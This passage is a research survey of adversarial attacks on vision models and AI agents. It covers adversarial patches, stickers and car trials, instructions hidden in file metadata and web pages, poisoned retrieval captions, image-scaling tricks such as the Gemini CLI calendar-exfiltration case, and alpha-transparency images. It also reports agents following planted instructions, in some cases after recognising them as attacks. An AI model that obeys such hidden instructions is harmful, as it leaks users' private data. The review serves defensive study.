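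A is the image x after software has pasted the patch p at location l, rotated or resized as t specifies. Because the average covers many images and locations, the attacker doesn't need to know what else will be in the picture and can publish the patch for other people to print.

In the best-known demonstration, VGG16, an older image network, labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. Placing a printed patch beside the banana changed the label to "toaster", with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues think this works because a classifier that gives one label per picture learns to pick out the most prominent item, and the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. In digital tests, a picture of a real toaster was much less effective than the patch.

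The researchers didn't report a success rate for the physical demonstration. When they tested the patch on a phone app whose model they didn't have, it worked only when it filled a large part of the picture. This may be partly because they hadn't optimised its colours for printing.

### Spectacle frames and stop signs

Sharif and colleagues confined their changes to the front of a pair of spectacles, which covered about 6% of the face image. They searched for one pattern that would mislead the model on many photographs of the wearer, shifting the frames slightly at random at each step. They also favoured smooth patterns and printable colours. Each printed front cost about 22 cents.

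Three of the researchers wore the frames in a room without outside windows, standing at a fixed distance from the camera. Each tried to avoid recognition by two face-recognition networks, one trained on 10 people and the other on 143. In five of the six tests, the network misidentified the wearer in at least 97% of photographs. The sixth test failed until the researcher put on larger frames, which worked in 80% of photographs.

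Impersonating a randomly chosen person was harder. It worked in about 88% to 100% of photographs in four tests but only about 16% in the other two. Operators often reject matches below a minimum confidence. Such a threshold reduced the success rate to zero in the two weakest tests, but it was still 48% to 100% in the other four.

Eykholt and colleagues tried to alter a stop sign so that a classifier would label it a speed limit sign. They optimised the perturbation over real photographs of signs as well as simulated changes, since simulation can miss physical effects, and limited it to patches resembling graffiti or abstract art. In the laboratory, they photographed the altered sign from 15 positions, at distances of 1.5 to 12 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees. The abstract stickers produced "Speed Limit 45" from every position and the graffiti from two-thirds of them. Some successes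 were narrow, such as one close, angled view in which the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37% and "Stop" 31%.

They then drove towards the sign with a phone camera on the car, starting about 76 metres away and going no faster than 20 miles an hour. The stickers worked in 84.8% of the sampled frames, and stickers made for a second classifier worked in 87.5%.

Those figures don't mean that a car would have driven through the junction. The researchers had built both classifiers and cropped each picture by hand. With partly random crops, the classifiers' average rate of giving the chosen label fell to 70% and 60%, though both still gave a wrong label at least 90% of the time. A car also needs a detector to find signs in the whole scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* describes the dispute that followed. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop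 signs* (2017) found that leading detectors withstood the attack, and Eykholt's group then reported that an improved version did fool a detector.

### Traffic signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently misled a commercial car's perception system. To find out how widely such attacks worked, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from popular brands, all 2023 or 2024 models. They presented the work, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at the NDSS security symposium in 2025.

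The researchers chose three published attacks that hide a sign from the detector and had already transferred between academic models, including the one from Eykholt's group. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt all three with advice from the inventors. They used two surrogate models to design stickers, put the stickers on stop and 25-mile-an-hour signs, and drove each car past the signs three times on the roof of a car park.

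Two of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign succeeded on every run, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, and the other 28 failed on every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers. Those papers' figures were also poor predictors of which attacks would work. An attack with a reported transfer rate of 89.8% failed on every car, while the attack from Eykholt's group, with a reported rate of 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

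#### Why memory changes the result

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars stored the signs they detected. They displayed a sign in front of each stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there.

A car that remembers signs needs only one good look. To hide a sign from it, an attack has to work throughout the approach, but an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. If the approach contains m separate chances to detect the sign, and the attack succeeds with probability f each time, the overall probabilities are

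- hiding a real sign: fᵐ
- making a false sign appear: 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With f = 0.5 and m = 5, these are about 3% and 97%. A test that averages over single frames would give 50% for both.

The researchers applied this reasoning to printed signs and academic detectors. With full access to the detector, the attack from Eykholt's group hid the stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10% at distances of 5 to 10 metres. Its estimated chance of hiding the sign for a whole approach was 6.6%. The formula probably underestimates this chance because it treats each view as independent, when an attack that works in one view is likely to work in the next.

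Memory can't explain all the failed attacks on real cars either, because the one car that didn't remember signs still resisted every attack. The cars also travelled at only 5 miles an hour, taking about 22 seconds to cover the 50-metre approach. At 25 miles an hour they would have had less than 5 seconds, with fewer chances to detect the sign.

A later trial fits the prediction that false signs are easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested generated signs on two commercial cars, clearing each car's memory between runs. Over ten passes per scenario, the cars' displays showed the false sign 97% of the time. The cars and the attack differed from those in Wang and colleagues' trial, so the two results aren't a controlled comparison.

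### Trials of 2026

#### Vehicles

Misleading a car's vision model doesn't necessarily change how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made more than 70% of detections fail had no effect on the complete driving system, which also includes tracking, planning and control. *Beyond Crash* (2026) measures the effect on steering. Its test vehicle was supposed to go straight, but patches shown on a phone screen made it steer left, go straight and steer right in the planned order in both test environments. This is strong evidence that the patches could control this vehicle, but not that they could control a production car.

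Signs with written commands are a physical form of prompt injection against vision-language models. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, such signs succeeded 81.8% of the time against DriveLM, a driving model. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, reports that the researchers used simulations and a miniature robotic car, and that changing a sign's colours could determine whether the attack worked. Ismail also says that existing autonomous vehicles aren't necessarily at risk.

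The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes black-and-white stripes that can make a vision system misjudge how far away an obstacle is.

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) tested camouflage on a 1:18 scale model car and reported success rates of 66% to 73%, depending on the type of vision model. These rates were lower than in the simulator, mainly because the simulated scenes didn't match the real ones.

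#### Faces and robots

*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) tested face-paint patterns on 20 people and found them less effective than on 3D models. The patterns made photographs of the same person look less alike to the recognition models, but not always enough to prevent a match. Several participants said they couldn't unlock their phones with Face ID while wearing one. In *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), participants held a phone near the lower part of their face, with a personalised patch on its screen. In successful attacks, a commercial camera still detected a face but couldn't verify whose it was.

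Attacks on robots can disrupt a longer sequence of actions. Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, made a patch using only the first part of a task and left it unchanged for the rest. The patch significantly reduced the robots' success rates in simulation and in real environments. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) has the harder goal of using a natural-looking patch to steer the robot towards an action the attacker has chosen. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) places its patch according to which object the attacker wants the robot to mishandle, and reports that the attack transfers between robot models.

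### How far the results generalise

Physical trials test whether the perturbation reaches the model intact, which digital experiments assume. Eykholt and colleagues conclude from their trials that defenders shouldn't rely on physical noise for protection. Trials on complete products can also reveal obstacles, such as the cars' memory for signs, that no test on single images would.

The number of photographs can make a trial look larger than it is. A hundred pictures of one turtle show how well that turtle works from different angles, but they are little evidence of how often another printed object would work. A trial can also have too few repeated runs. An attack that succeeds half the time has a one in eight chance of failing three runs in a row, so Wang and colleagues' result for any single combination is uncertain. However, 28 complete failures out of 30 are clear evidence that the attack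 does not generally succeed.

Most of the trials also took place in favourable or narrow conditions, such as steady indoor light or a sunny afternoon, and many attacked models that the researchers had trained or chosen themselves. Testing products avoids reliance on such models but makes the results harder to explain. Wang and colleagues, for example, could only guess why one car's stop-sign function was so vulnerable. Larger outdoor trials are also difficult because they take so long. Three runs with each of 14 signs took the same team more than two hours per car, and they estimated that 30 runs with each would take at least ten hours, by which time the light would have changed completely.

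## Inputs hidden in file metadata

The attacks described so far alter something the model is certain to receive, such as pixels, words or a sign in front of a camera. An attacker can also write into a file's metadata, which people rarely open and which may describe the content, the device that recorded it or how to display it. Text planted there can go unnoticed until the file reaches its target, so metadata is a convenient place to store an input before an attack. But the text affects a model only if some software reads the metadata field and passes its contents to the model.

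### What a file holds besides its content

Cameras automatically write EXIF (Exchangeable Image File Format) fields into each photograph. According to *LLMs on support of privacy and security of mobile apps* (2025), these can include the time, the camera's model and serial number, and GPS coordinates, and users rarely notice them because they aren't visible in the picture. EXIF can also hold a thumbnail, a small copy of the picture for quick previews. Some editing programs change the main picture without updating the thumbnail, so software that classified the thumbnail to save time would be analyzing a different picture from the one a person opens.

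Other standards and file types have their own fields:

| Metadata | Found in | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| EXIF | Photographs | Time, place, camera settings, orientation, thumbnail |
| IPTC | Press and archive photographs | Caption, keywords, photographer, credit |
| XMP | Images, PDFs and other media | Descriptions, rights, editing history |
| PNG text chunks | PNG images | Pairs of a keyword and a text, such as a title or comment |
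| ID3 | MP3 audio | Title, artist, lyrics, comments, cover picture |
| Document properties | PDF and office files | Title, author, subject, keywords |
| DICOM tags | Medical scans | Patient details, clinical notes, scanner settings |

DICOM tags hold an especially wide range of information. According to *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026), they include patients' names, dates of birth and record numbers, the names of referring doctors, and detailed clinical notes. Some fields in these formats accept only numbers or codes, but many accept free text, and the formats don't require any of it to be true.

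*LLM Prompt Obfuscation*, an entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, describes ways to hide a prompt injection from people and automatic filters, such as tiny text, text in the background colour and encoded text. For inputs other than text, it lists pixels and file metadata as hiding places, with EXIF, ID3 tags and document metadata as examples of the latter. The entry gives no success rates.

### One photograph, three systems

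A photograph of a dog can carry an instruction to a language model in its EXIF description field. The instruction's effect depends on the system that receives the file.

An image classifier like those in the earlier experiments receives only the picture's brightness values, not the description containing the instruction. It therefore labels the dog exactly as it would have without the added text.

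A chat service usually works the same way, at least for the picture itself. OpenAI's current developer guide, which covers GPT-6 Astra, says the model doesn't process original file names or metadata. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* says the same of ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Vision* guide says Claude doesn't parse or receive image metadata.

These are the companies' descriptions of their own products, and they cover only what the model receives as an image. A service may also give the model tools that open uploaded files. According to OpenAI's FAQ, for example, ChatGPT may use tools to analyse uploaded videos. The instruction would reach the model as text if a tool printed the photograph's description field, or if an application built on either model copied that field into the prompt.

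Suppose a photo archive uses an agent to write catalogue entries. One of the agent's tools lists the EXIF fields of each new picture, and software puts that list in the language model's prompt. If an attacker has planted an instruction in one of those fields, it appears in the same text as the archive's own instructions. The model may then follow it, although an archivist who opens the picture would not see it in the image.

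In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) use the term "perception gap" for a difference between what people and software get from the same file. They studied digital forensics, where investigators examine seized devices and the suspect may have written much of what is on them. One of their examples is an instruction in an image's EXIF field. Forensic tools extract the field, but an examiner who only views the picture misses it. A language model receives the instruction if the tools pass the field on as text, but not if they pass only image data.

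A planted metadata field can also mislead a model without containing an instruction. Breitinger and colleagues give the example of GPS coordinates that contradict the scene in a photograph. A model that relies on the coordinates may report the wrong place, and a filter that looks for instructions will miss them. People can make this mistake too, but a model that receives both the picture and the coordinates could in principle detect the conflict.

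### The orientation tag

The EXIF orientation tag can affect even a system that uses only pixels. Many cameras store the picture as the sensor recorded it and add this tag, a number from 1 to 8 that specifies how software should rotate or mirror the picture for display. A value of 1 means no change, 3 means a half turn, and 6 means a quarter turn clockwise.

A phone held upright might store a photo of a dog as a grid 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high, with the dog sideways, and set the EXIF orientation tag to 6. A viewer that applies the tag shows an upright dog in a picture 3,000 pixels wide and 4,000 high. If the software that prepares images for a model ignores the tag, the model gets the sideways dog. A person checking the file in an ordinary viewer wouldn't see the problem.

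A model could make errors if its software ignores an image's orientation tag that a person's viewer applies. OpenAI says its models may misinterpret rotated or upside-down images and text, and Anthropic gives a similar warning and advises users to send correctly oriented images. An attacker has little control over the result, though, because the tag offers only eight arrangements of the same pixels and can't carry a message. An operator can ensure that people and models see the same picture by applying the tag before anyone or any model views it, and then deleting the tag.

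### Poisoned captions in a retrieval system

*Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026) describes the most detailed experiment on metadata, an attack on captions in a database. The target was retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up material related to a question and gives it to a model as context for the answer. The database held images with text such as captions, tags and alt-text (a web page's description of an image). The attackers could change or add text but could not alter the images, and they were assumed to know nothing about the models inside the system.

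The part that looks things up, called the retriever, turns the question, each image and each caption into embeddings, lists of numbers in which similar meanings lie close together. In the design that Edemacu and Shokri describe, it then ranks each entry by

score = α · s(question, image) + (1 − α) · s(question, caption)

where s is the similarity of two embeddings and α sets the weight of the image. Suppose α is 0.5 and the image has a similarity of 0.3 to the question. With a genuine caption whose similarity is 0.6, the entry scores 0.45. If an attacker adds the same image with a caption whose similarity is 0.8, the new entry scores 0.55 and comes first, though its picture is no different.

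The caption also has to fit the image well enough to pass a consistency check. Edemacu and Shokri therefore found each caption in three steps:

1. A language model writes many candidate captions for the image and the target question, all containing the false information.
2. The attacker discards candidates whose embeddings are too far from the image's.
3. From the rest, the attacker picks the one closest to the question.

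The researchers added one poisoned caption for each question and tested four retrievers with two models that wrote the answers, BLIP-2 and LLaVA. They used 230 questions from MultimodalQA and 2,511 from WebQA, both public collections. The system retrieved one entry per question for MultimodalQA and two for WebQA. An attack counted as successful if the system's answer appeared in the poisoned caption.

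| Retriever | Found a right image before the attack (MultimodalQA / WebQA) | MultimodalQA success, BLIP-2 / LLaVA | WebQA success, BLIP-2 / LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 96.5% / 66.1% | 50.0% / 40.1% | 64.5% / 52.4% |
| FLAVA | 69.1% / 68.4% | 48.0% / 36.6% | 63.9% / 51.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 97.8% / 78.5% | 53.0% / 40.1% | 66.7% / 54.7% |
| SigLIP | 15.2% / 15.7% | 91.6% / 73.3% | 25.4% / 24.2% |

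The paper's headline success rate of up to 91% comes from SigLIP, which found the right image for only 15.2% of the MultimodalQA questions before the attack. A retriever this weak is a poor guide to real systems. Success rates against the other three retrievers ranged from about 37% to 67%, which is still high for an attacker who changes no pixels and adds one caption per question.

The success measure is also flawed. On WebQA, SigLIP retrieved the poisoned caption for 11.4% of questions, yet the reported success rate with BLIP-2 was 25.4%, probably because some answers matched words in the caption by coincidence. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of harm. With CLIP and LLaVA, the share of correct answers fell from 59.6% to 41.3% on MultimodalQA and from 38.3% to 7.9% on WebQA.

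Edemacu and Shokri tried two defences. Rewording the questions barely helped, even though the attacker had written each caption for one exact wording. With CLIP and BLIP-2 on WebQA, rewording lowered the attack's success rate only from 64.5% to 60.3%. Checking whether captions matched their images didn't work either, because the poisoned captions were about as similar to the images as the genuine ones were. BLIP-2 and LLaVA date from 2023, and newer models may be better at detecting when a caption contradicts an image.

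The experiment used database metadata, not EXIF. An archive that fills its caption column from fields in uploaded files would connect the two, but the experiment didn't include that step.

### Tests with metadata inside files

There appears to be no published controlled study of EXIF as a carrier for adversarial inputs. The closest experiments used other fields or other files.

*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested PDF metadata as one of 16 places to put instructions for an agent. The agent used the open-source framework DeepSeek Harness and one DeepSeek language model. The researchers built real PDFs, extracted the text that the model would see, and compared the results with a version in which they supplied the metadata as plain text. They ran each version 455 times, covering 35 attacker goals and 13 ways of wording or disguising the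 instruction. The tools for sending email, running commands and moving money were imitations that only recorded the agent's attempts.

Instructions hidden in PDF metadata succeeded in 3.3% of runs with real PDFs and 6.4% with plain text. The average across all 16 hiding places was 5.6%, so PDF metadata was not unusually effective. The gap between real files and plain text was much larger for instructions written in invisible Unicode characters, which succeeded in 25.5% of runs with files and none with plain text. A test that pastes the planted text straight into a prompt can therefore overstate or understate how often an attack succeeds with real files.

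Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Defense*, tested an attack closer to one that uses EXIF metadata. They hid instructions in an email signature's logo, either in its pixels or in a PNG text chunk, and had a system of several agents process the email. The undefended system leaked secrets in every attack. But the researchers had given it a tool that extracts hidden content from images, and they state that the instructions do nothing until such a tool runs. The 100% rate therefore shows what can happen after extraction, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary systems extract such content.

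Breitinger and colleagues include EXIF in their classification of attacks, but their experiments used ordinary text files. In one, a disk held two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note labelling them as pictures of a triceratops. An agent using a small Gemma model reported finding no pictures classified as rhinos, and cited the note. The forensic software had given it every file as text, so it couldn't view the photographs. When the researchers added a tool that supplied the images, the model identified the contradiction, but the fix didn't work for the other model they tried.

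Each demonstration was a single live run with a model small enough to use on a local computer. In the researchers' wider tests, such notes misled larger models less often, and many attacks failed because the agent never opened the note. Text planted in EXIF would likewise have no effect if the agent didn't read the field.

### Injected instructions on the web

People already put instructions for AI systems in the unseen parts of web pages. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for phrases typical of prompt injection. They added matches from two services that scan the internet for servers, then reviewed the results to exclude tutorials and news articles about the subject. They confirmed 15,387 injected instructions on 11,722 pages.

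| Location | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page | 7,887 | 51.3% |
| Elements of the page itself | 4,608 | 29.9% |
| Structured data for search engines and other software | 1,996 | 13.0% |
| Comments in the page's code | 675 | 4.4% |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1.4% |

The survey found 213 instructions in "meta" tags and eight in page titles, on 96 pages (the paper's text gives 221 for the meta tags alone). Many were in the tags that messaging and social media services read to build link previews, so an instruction could reach a system that never opens the page. About 70% of all the instructions in the survey were in places that browsers don't display. The survey is good evidence that people use hidden web text in this way, but it didn't cover data inside image files, so it can't show how common planted EXIF text is.

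Thousands of the instructions were not malicious, and either told AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material or tried to make automated visitors reveal that they were automated. The counts are a minimum, because a search for known English phrases misses instructions that are disguised or written in other languages.

Khodayari and colleagues then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the instructions. Models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text and in 1.1% when they received its HTML. The researchers suggest that the HTML helped models resist the instruction by showing that the text came from a hidden part of the page. These rates combine all locations, so they don't measure how well instructions in page metadata work. *Silent Egress* (2026) studied metadata more directly, using instructions in a page's description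 tag to tell an agent to send private data to an outside address.

### Cleaning the file and its costs

The simplest defence is to delete all metadata before passing a file on. This has almost no downside for a classifier that uses only pixels, provided the software first applies the orientation tag and any colour profile. Other systems need some of the metadata. A photo archive needs dates and credits, and *The Protocol Genome A Self Supervised Learning Framework from DICOM Headers* (2025) describes a medical model that learns from scan headers. The paper recommends checking that headers follow the expected format and using digital signatures to detect forged ones.

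Deleting metadata can also remove evidence of where a picture came from. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) contrasts EXIF, which anyone can alter, with signed records that follow the C2PA standard for tracing a file's origin. A service that strips all metadata loses both, so it may need to check the signed record first and store the result.

An allow-list keeps only the metadata fields the system needs. It works best with fields that have a strict format, because software can accept a date or a pair of coordinates and reject anything else. A free-text caption is harder to check. An allow-list also doesn't catch false values, such as an invented date in the right format.

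Re-encoding decodes the picture and writes a new file from the pixels. This removes the metadata only if the program doesn't copy the old fields into the new file. Yocam and colleagues warn that commercial tools that rebuild files to make them safe don't reliably remove metadata. Re-encoding as JPEG also loses some detail, and the new file no longer matches the original's digital fingerprint, which matters in a criminal investigation. The operator can keep the original and give the model a copy, but must then store both.

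### Handling text that has to reach the model

When a model needs the captions or notes in a file, the operator should mark that text as untrusted and limit what the model can do after reading it. Marking the text is weak protection on its own. Breitinger and colleagues suggest telling the model that the files are evidence, not instructions, but they caution that the effect varies, and they didn't test it. In one of their demonstrations, the model identified a planted note as a possible attack but still contacted the outside address. Khodayari and colleagues also saw six cases in which a model recognised an injected instruction and still followed it.

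Other software can enforce limits without relying on the model's judgement. In the defence by Yocam and colleagues, the software that runs the tools labels text extracted from an image as untrusted, then blocks sensitive actions, such as sending email, if that text has influenced them. This stopped all the attacks in their test, while a keyword scanner let 62.5% through. At first, it also blocked legitimate work, so the system completed only 67% of ordinary tasks. Adding a logged procedure for approving trusted content raised this to 100%, but someone has to set the rules for approval. Such limits also can't prevent a false caption from producing a false answer.

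An operator also needs a log of what reached the model, including which file and field each piece of text came from. That information is easy to lose. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) examines instructions hidden on the pages of PDFs and notes that converting a PDF to plain text can discard the evidence that a reader couldn't see the instructions. PromptGuard, a filter for prompt injections, missed many of them when it received only the extracted text. Ying and colleagues recommend keeping the text labeled with its source and file type.

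A log of the model's inputs will contain any private metadata the model receives, such as home locations and patients' names, so the operator has to restrict access to it and delete old entries. To find out which metadata fields reach the model, the operator can put a different harmless word in each field of a test file, send the file through the system and search the log for those words.

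## Pictures that change between the file and the model

A person and a model can get different pictures from the same file, even after its metadata has been deleted. Many systems shrink large images before the model receives them, and many discard transparency. An attacker who knows how the software does this can make a file that shows a cat in an ordinary viewer but reaches the model as a picture of a dog, which the model then labels correctly.

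### Shrinking by ten on each side

Many image classifiers accept only one size of image. VGG19, an older network, takes 224 by 224 pixels, so software has to shrink almost every photograph first. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies some pixels and ignores the rest.

Shrinking a picture from 2,240 by 2,240 pixels to 224 by 224 turns every 10-by-10 block into one pixel. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies that pixel from one of the 100 in the block, and the other 99 have no effect. An attacker can therefore control the entire small image by replacing only the copied pixels, which make up 1% of the original. At full size, the replaced pixels are isolated specks that a person may not notice.

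Area scaling averages all 100 pixels instead. Suppose a block is white (brightness 1) and the attacker wants it to appear black (0) in the scaled image. One black pixel in the right place is enough under nearest-neighbour scaling, but under area scaling it lowers the average only to 0.99. The attacker would have to blacken the whole block, which a person would see.

Other methods take a weighted average of a small window of pixels. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out a limit on the share of pixels that can affect the result. For a square image it is

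r ≤ σ² / β²

where β is the factor by which each side shrinks and σ is the width of the window in pixels. The share can't exceed 100%, even when overlapping windows push the formula above 1. The table applies the limit to a tenfold reduction, using the window widths that Quiring and colleagues found in three popular software libraries.

| Scaling method | OpenCV and TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|
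| Nearest-neighbour | 1% | 1% |
| Bilinear | 4% | 100% |
| Bicubic | 16% | 100% |
| Area | 100% | 100% |

Pillow widens its bilinear and bicubic windows as it shrinks an image further, while the examined versions of OpenCV and TensorFlow kept the windows fixed. A defender therefore needs to know both the scaling method and which library does the scaling.

### From sheep to wolf

*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, a paper from 2017, described the downscaling attack as a way to make an image that means one thing at full size and another when small. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, automated it. Given a source picture S for people and a target picture T for the model, their software looks for the smallest change Δ such that

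scale(S + Δ) ≈ T

The classifier doesn't appear in this formula, and scaling is a weighted sum of pixels, so standard optimisation software can solve the problem without the model's gradients. But the attacker needs to know the scaling method and the final size of the image.

Xiao and colleagues found that the default scaling methods in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three frameworks for building neural networks, were all vulnerable. They also tested image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, whose scaling methods were not public. For each service, 150 test images were enough to infer the method and size.

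They then altered 935 pictures of other things so that each would become a picture of a sheep when shrunk. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every one "sheep" or "goat". Azure tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with over 90% confidence. These results are from 2019. When the paper appeared, the three Chinese companies had confirmed the problem and were working on fixes.

The attack has practical limits. If the picture is only slightly larger than the model's input, shrinking it ignores few pixels, so the attacker can leave little of the source unchanged. A dark target hidden in a white picture leaves visible dots. Cropping, blurring or rotating the picture before shrinking it can also spoil the effect, unless the attacker knows about that step and allows for it.

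The same method can help poison training data. A person checking a training set might see a sheep correctly labelled "sheep", but when the training software shrinks the image, it becomes a picture of a wolf, and the model learns the wrong label. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) examines this use.

### Testing the repairs

In a scaling attack, the scaled-down image must produce the target's label, and a person must not notice the target in the large image. Quiring and colleagues tested the first requirement with VGG19 and 600 source pictures, and the second with 36 people.

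The model almost always gave the small image the label the attacker wanted, even with Pillow. People missed most of the hidden pictures when OpenCV or TensorFlow shrank each side by a factor of more than five, but they always spotted them with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods.

The researchers also designed attacks specifically for area scaling. These produced the target's label every time, but they overwrote so much of the source that the target was visible in every image before scaling. Choosing a source that already resembled the target didn't solve the problem.

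Under area scaling, pixels altered to exploit a weaker scaling method still contribute a little to the average, and this noise can make the model mislabel the original picture. Quiring and colleagues therefore built a filter that finds the pixels the scaler will use and replaces each with the median of the neighbouring pixels that it won't use. The filter stopped all the standard attacks and restored the original label in at least 99.6% of cases. On unaltered pictures, it preserved the correct output about 99% of the time.

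An attacker who knew about the median filter had little success until they could change 40% of the pixels around each sampled point, and changing even 20% left clear traces. The evidence for this defence is much stronger than for most defences in the field because the researchers could analyse every step of the scaling code, which nobody can yet do for a large neural network.

*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about antialiasing, which smooths a picture before sampling it. Turning it on stopped the attack as the paper defined it, but reduced performance by a couple of percent.

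Software can also look for attacks by comparing a picture before and after shrinking. In one example from Xiao and colleagues, the similarity between the before and after brightness values was 0.96 for an ordinary sheep picture and 0.50 for the altered one. But an operator who relies on detection must still decide what to do with rejected images, which is one reason Quiring and colleagues preferred prevention.

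### Hidden instructions for AI assistants

Newer models often accept images of different sizes, but the software around them may still shrink large ones. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, showed that this shrinking is enough for a prompt injection. It describes pictures that look harmless at full size but reveal written instructions when shrunk.

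The attack worked on Google's Gemini CLI (a command-line tool for programmers), Vertex AI Studio (a developer studio), Gemini's web chat and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI product from another company. In the main demonstration, a user gave Gemini CLI a picture, and the tool sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an outside email address.

The theft also depended on a connection to other apps that by default approved every action without asking the user. Gemini CLI showed no preview of the shrunken picture. Vertex AI Studio showed the full-size picture, so a careful user would have checked the wrong image. Trail of Bits demonstrated that the attack was possible on these products but did not report how often it succeeded.

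Trail of Bits proposed three fixes:

- Limit the dimensions of uploaded images and avoid shrinking them at all.
- If the system does transform an image, show the user the version the model receives, including in command-line and programming tools.
- Require the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

The company advises against relying on whichever scaling method seems least vulnerable. This appears to conflict with Quiring and colleagues' support for area scaling, but they tested hiding one photograph inside another. A hidden instruction only has to be legible, and an attacker doesn't have to store it in a few sampled pixels.

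In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this kind in November. They generated busy scenes, such as foliage or woven cloth, in which the pattern of light and dark spells out words. The fine texture hides the words at full size, and shrinking the image removes the texture. Averaging may not stop this method, because it smooths away the texture but preserves the broad pattern that forms the words.

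One study tested 300 images on four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. An attack counted as successful if the model reported the hidden text when shown the shrunken image but not when shown the 512-by-512-pixel original.

| Size after shrinking (pixels per side) | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 | 5.60% |

Zhao and colleagues got the highest figure by deliberately shrinking images to an extreme 64 pixels, and they don't assume that real systems do this. They measured what models reported but not what people could see in the large picture. When they put the images on web pages, the hidden text changed an AI agent's behaviour in only about 4% of cases.

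An attacker who can query the target may do better. *Chameleon* (2025) repeatedly adjusts its images based on the target model's responses. It reports a success rate of 84.5% across different scaling factors, compared with 32.1% for images that weren't adjusted this way.

### Transparency and the background

Some image formats, including PNG, can store a fourth number for each pixel alongside red, green and blue. This number, called alpha, runs from 0 for fully transparent to 1 for fully opaque. A viewer uses it to blend the stored colour with whatever lies behind the picture:

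displayed colour = α · stored colour + (1 − α) · background

Most image models take only red, green and blue. The loader, the code that reads the file, often discards alpha and passes on the stored colours at full strength. Two grey pixels show the consequence, with brightness again running from 0 for black to 1 for white:

| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Stored brightness | 0.2 | 0 |
| Alpha | 0.5 | 0.4 |
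| Displayed on a white background | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Displayed on a black background | 0.1 | 0 |
| Passed to the model without alpha | 0.2 | 0 |

The pixels look identical on a white page, but the model receives two different shades. A picture made of such pixels can contain a pattern that only the model receives. Alpha, the transparency value, can also make pixels with equal stored color values look different on the page, creating a pattern that only people see.

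In *AlphaDog* (NDSS 2025), Xia and Chen examined 80 open-source models and 20 commercial services and found that 98 of the 100 discarded alpha. OpenCV did so by default when reading a file. TensorFlow and Pillow could keep it, but programmers usually removed it. The two exceptions, both Google services, blended the picture with a background of their own, so attacking them required specially made images.

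The researchers made 6,500 attack images and reported a 100% success rate on systems that accepted the file format. Every system accepted PNG. In their examples, ChatGPT read a 20 mph sign as 75 mph, and Amazon's Rekognition identified a picture as Barack Obama with 99.9% confidence when people saw Joe Biden.

The figure of 98 out of 100 is more informative than the perfect success rate. Once a loader discards alpha, the model receives an ordinary picture chosen by the attacker, and nothing about that picture should make the model fail. Testing thousands of images on the same loader therefore adds little.

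All twenty people who looked at the attack images saw the intended picture and noticed nothing odd. The method has two main limits. It works only on grey areas, because one alpha value fades red, green and blue together and can't change the balance between them. An image made for a white background may also reveal traces of the hidden picture in a viewer with a grey background, such as Preview on a Mac.

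#### Earlier experiments and video

Researchers had demonstrated the idea a year earlier. *Transparency Attacks* (2024) includes a picture that people saw as an airplane and an AI model described as a baby carriage. In *Exploiting Alpha Transparency in Language and Vision-Based AI Systems*, Noever and McKee (2024) report that their earlier work misled 16 vision systems. They then tested GPT-4 Vision and Google's Gemini. In one example, people saw a rising share price while GPT-4 Vision described a falling one. In another, a portrait of Thomas Edison hid an instruction to tell a joke about a Tesla car, and the model told one.

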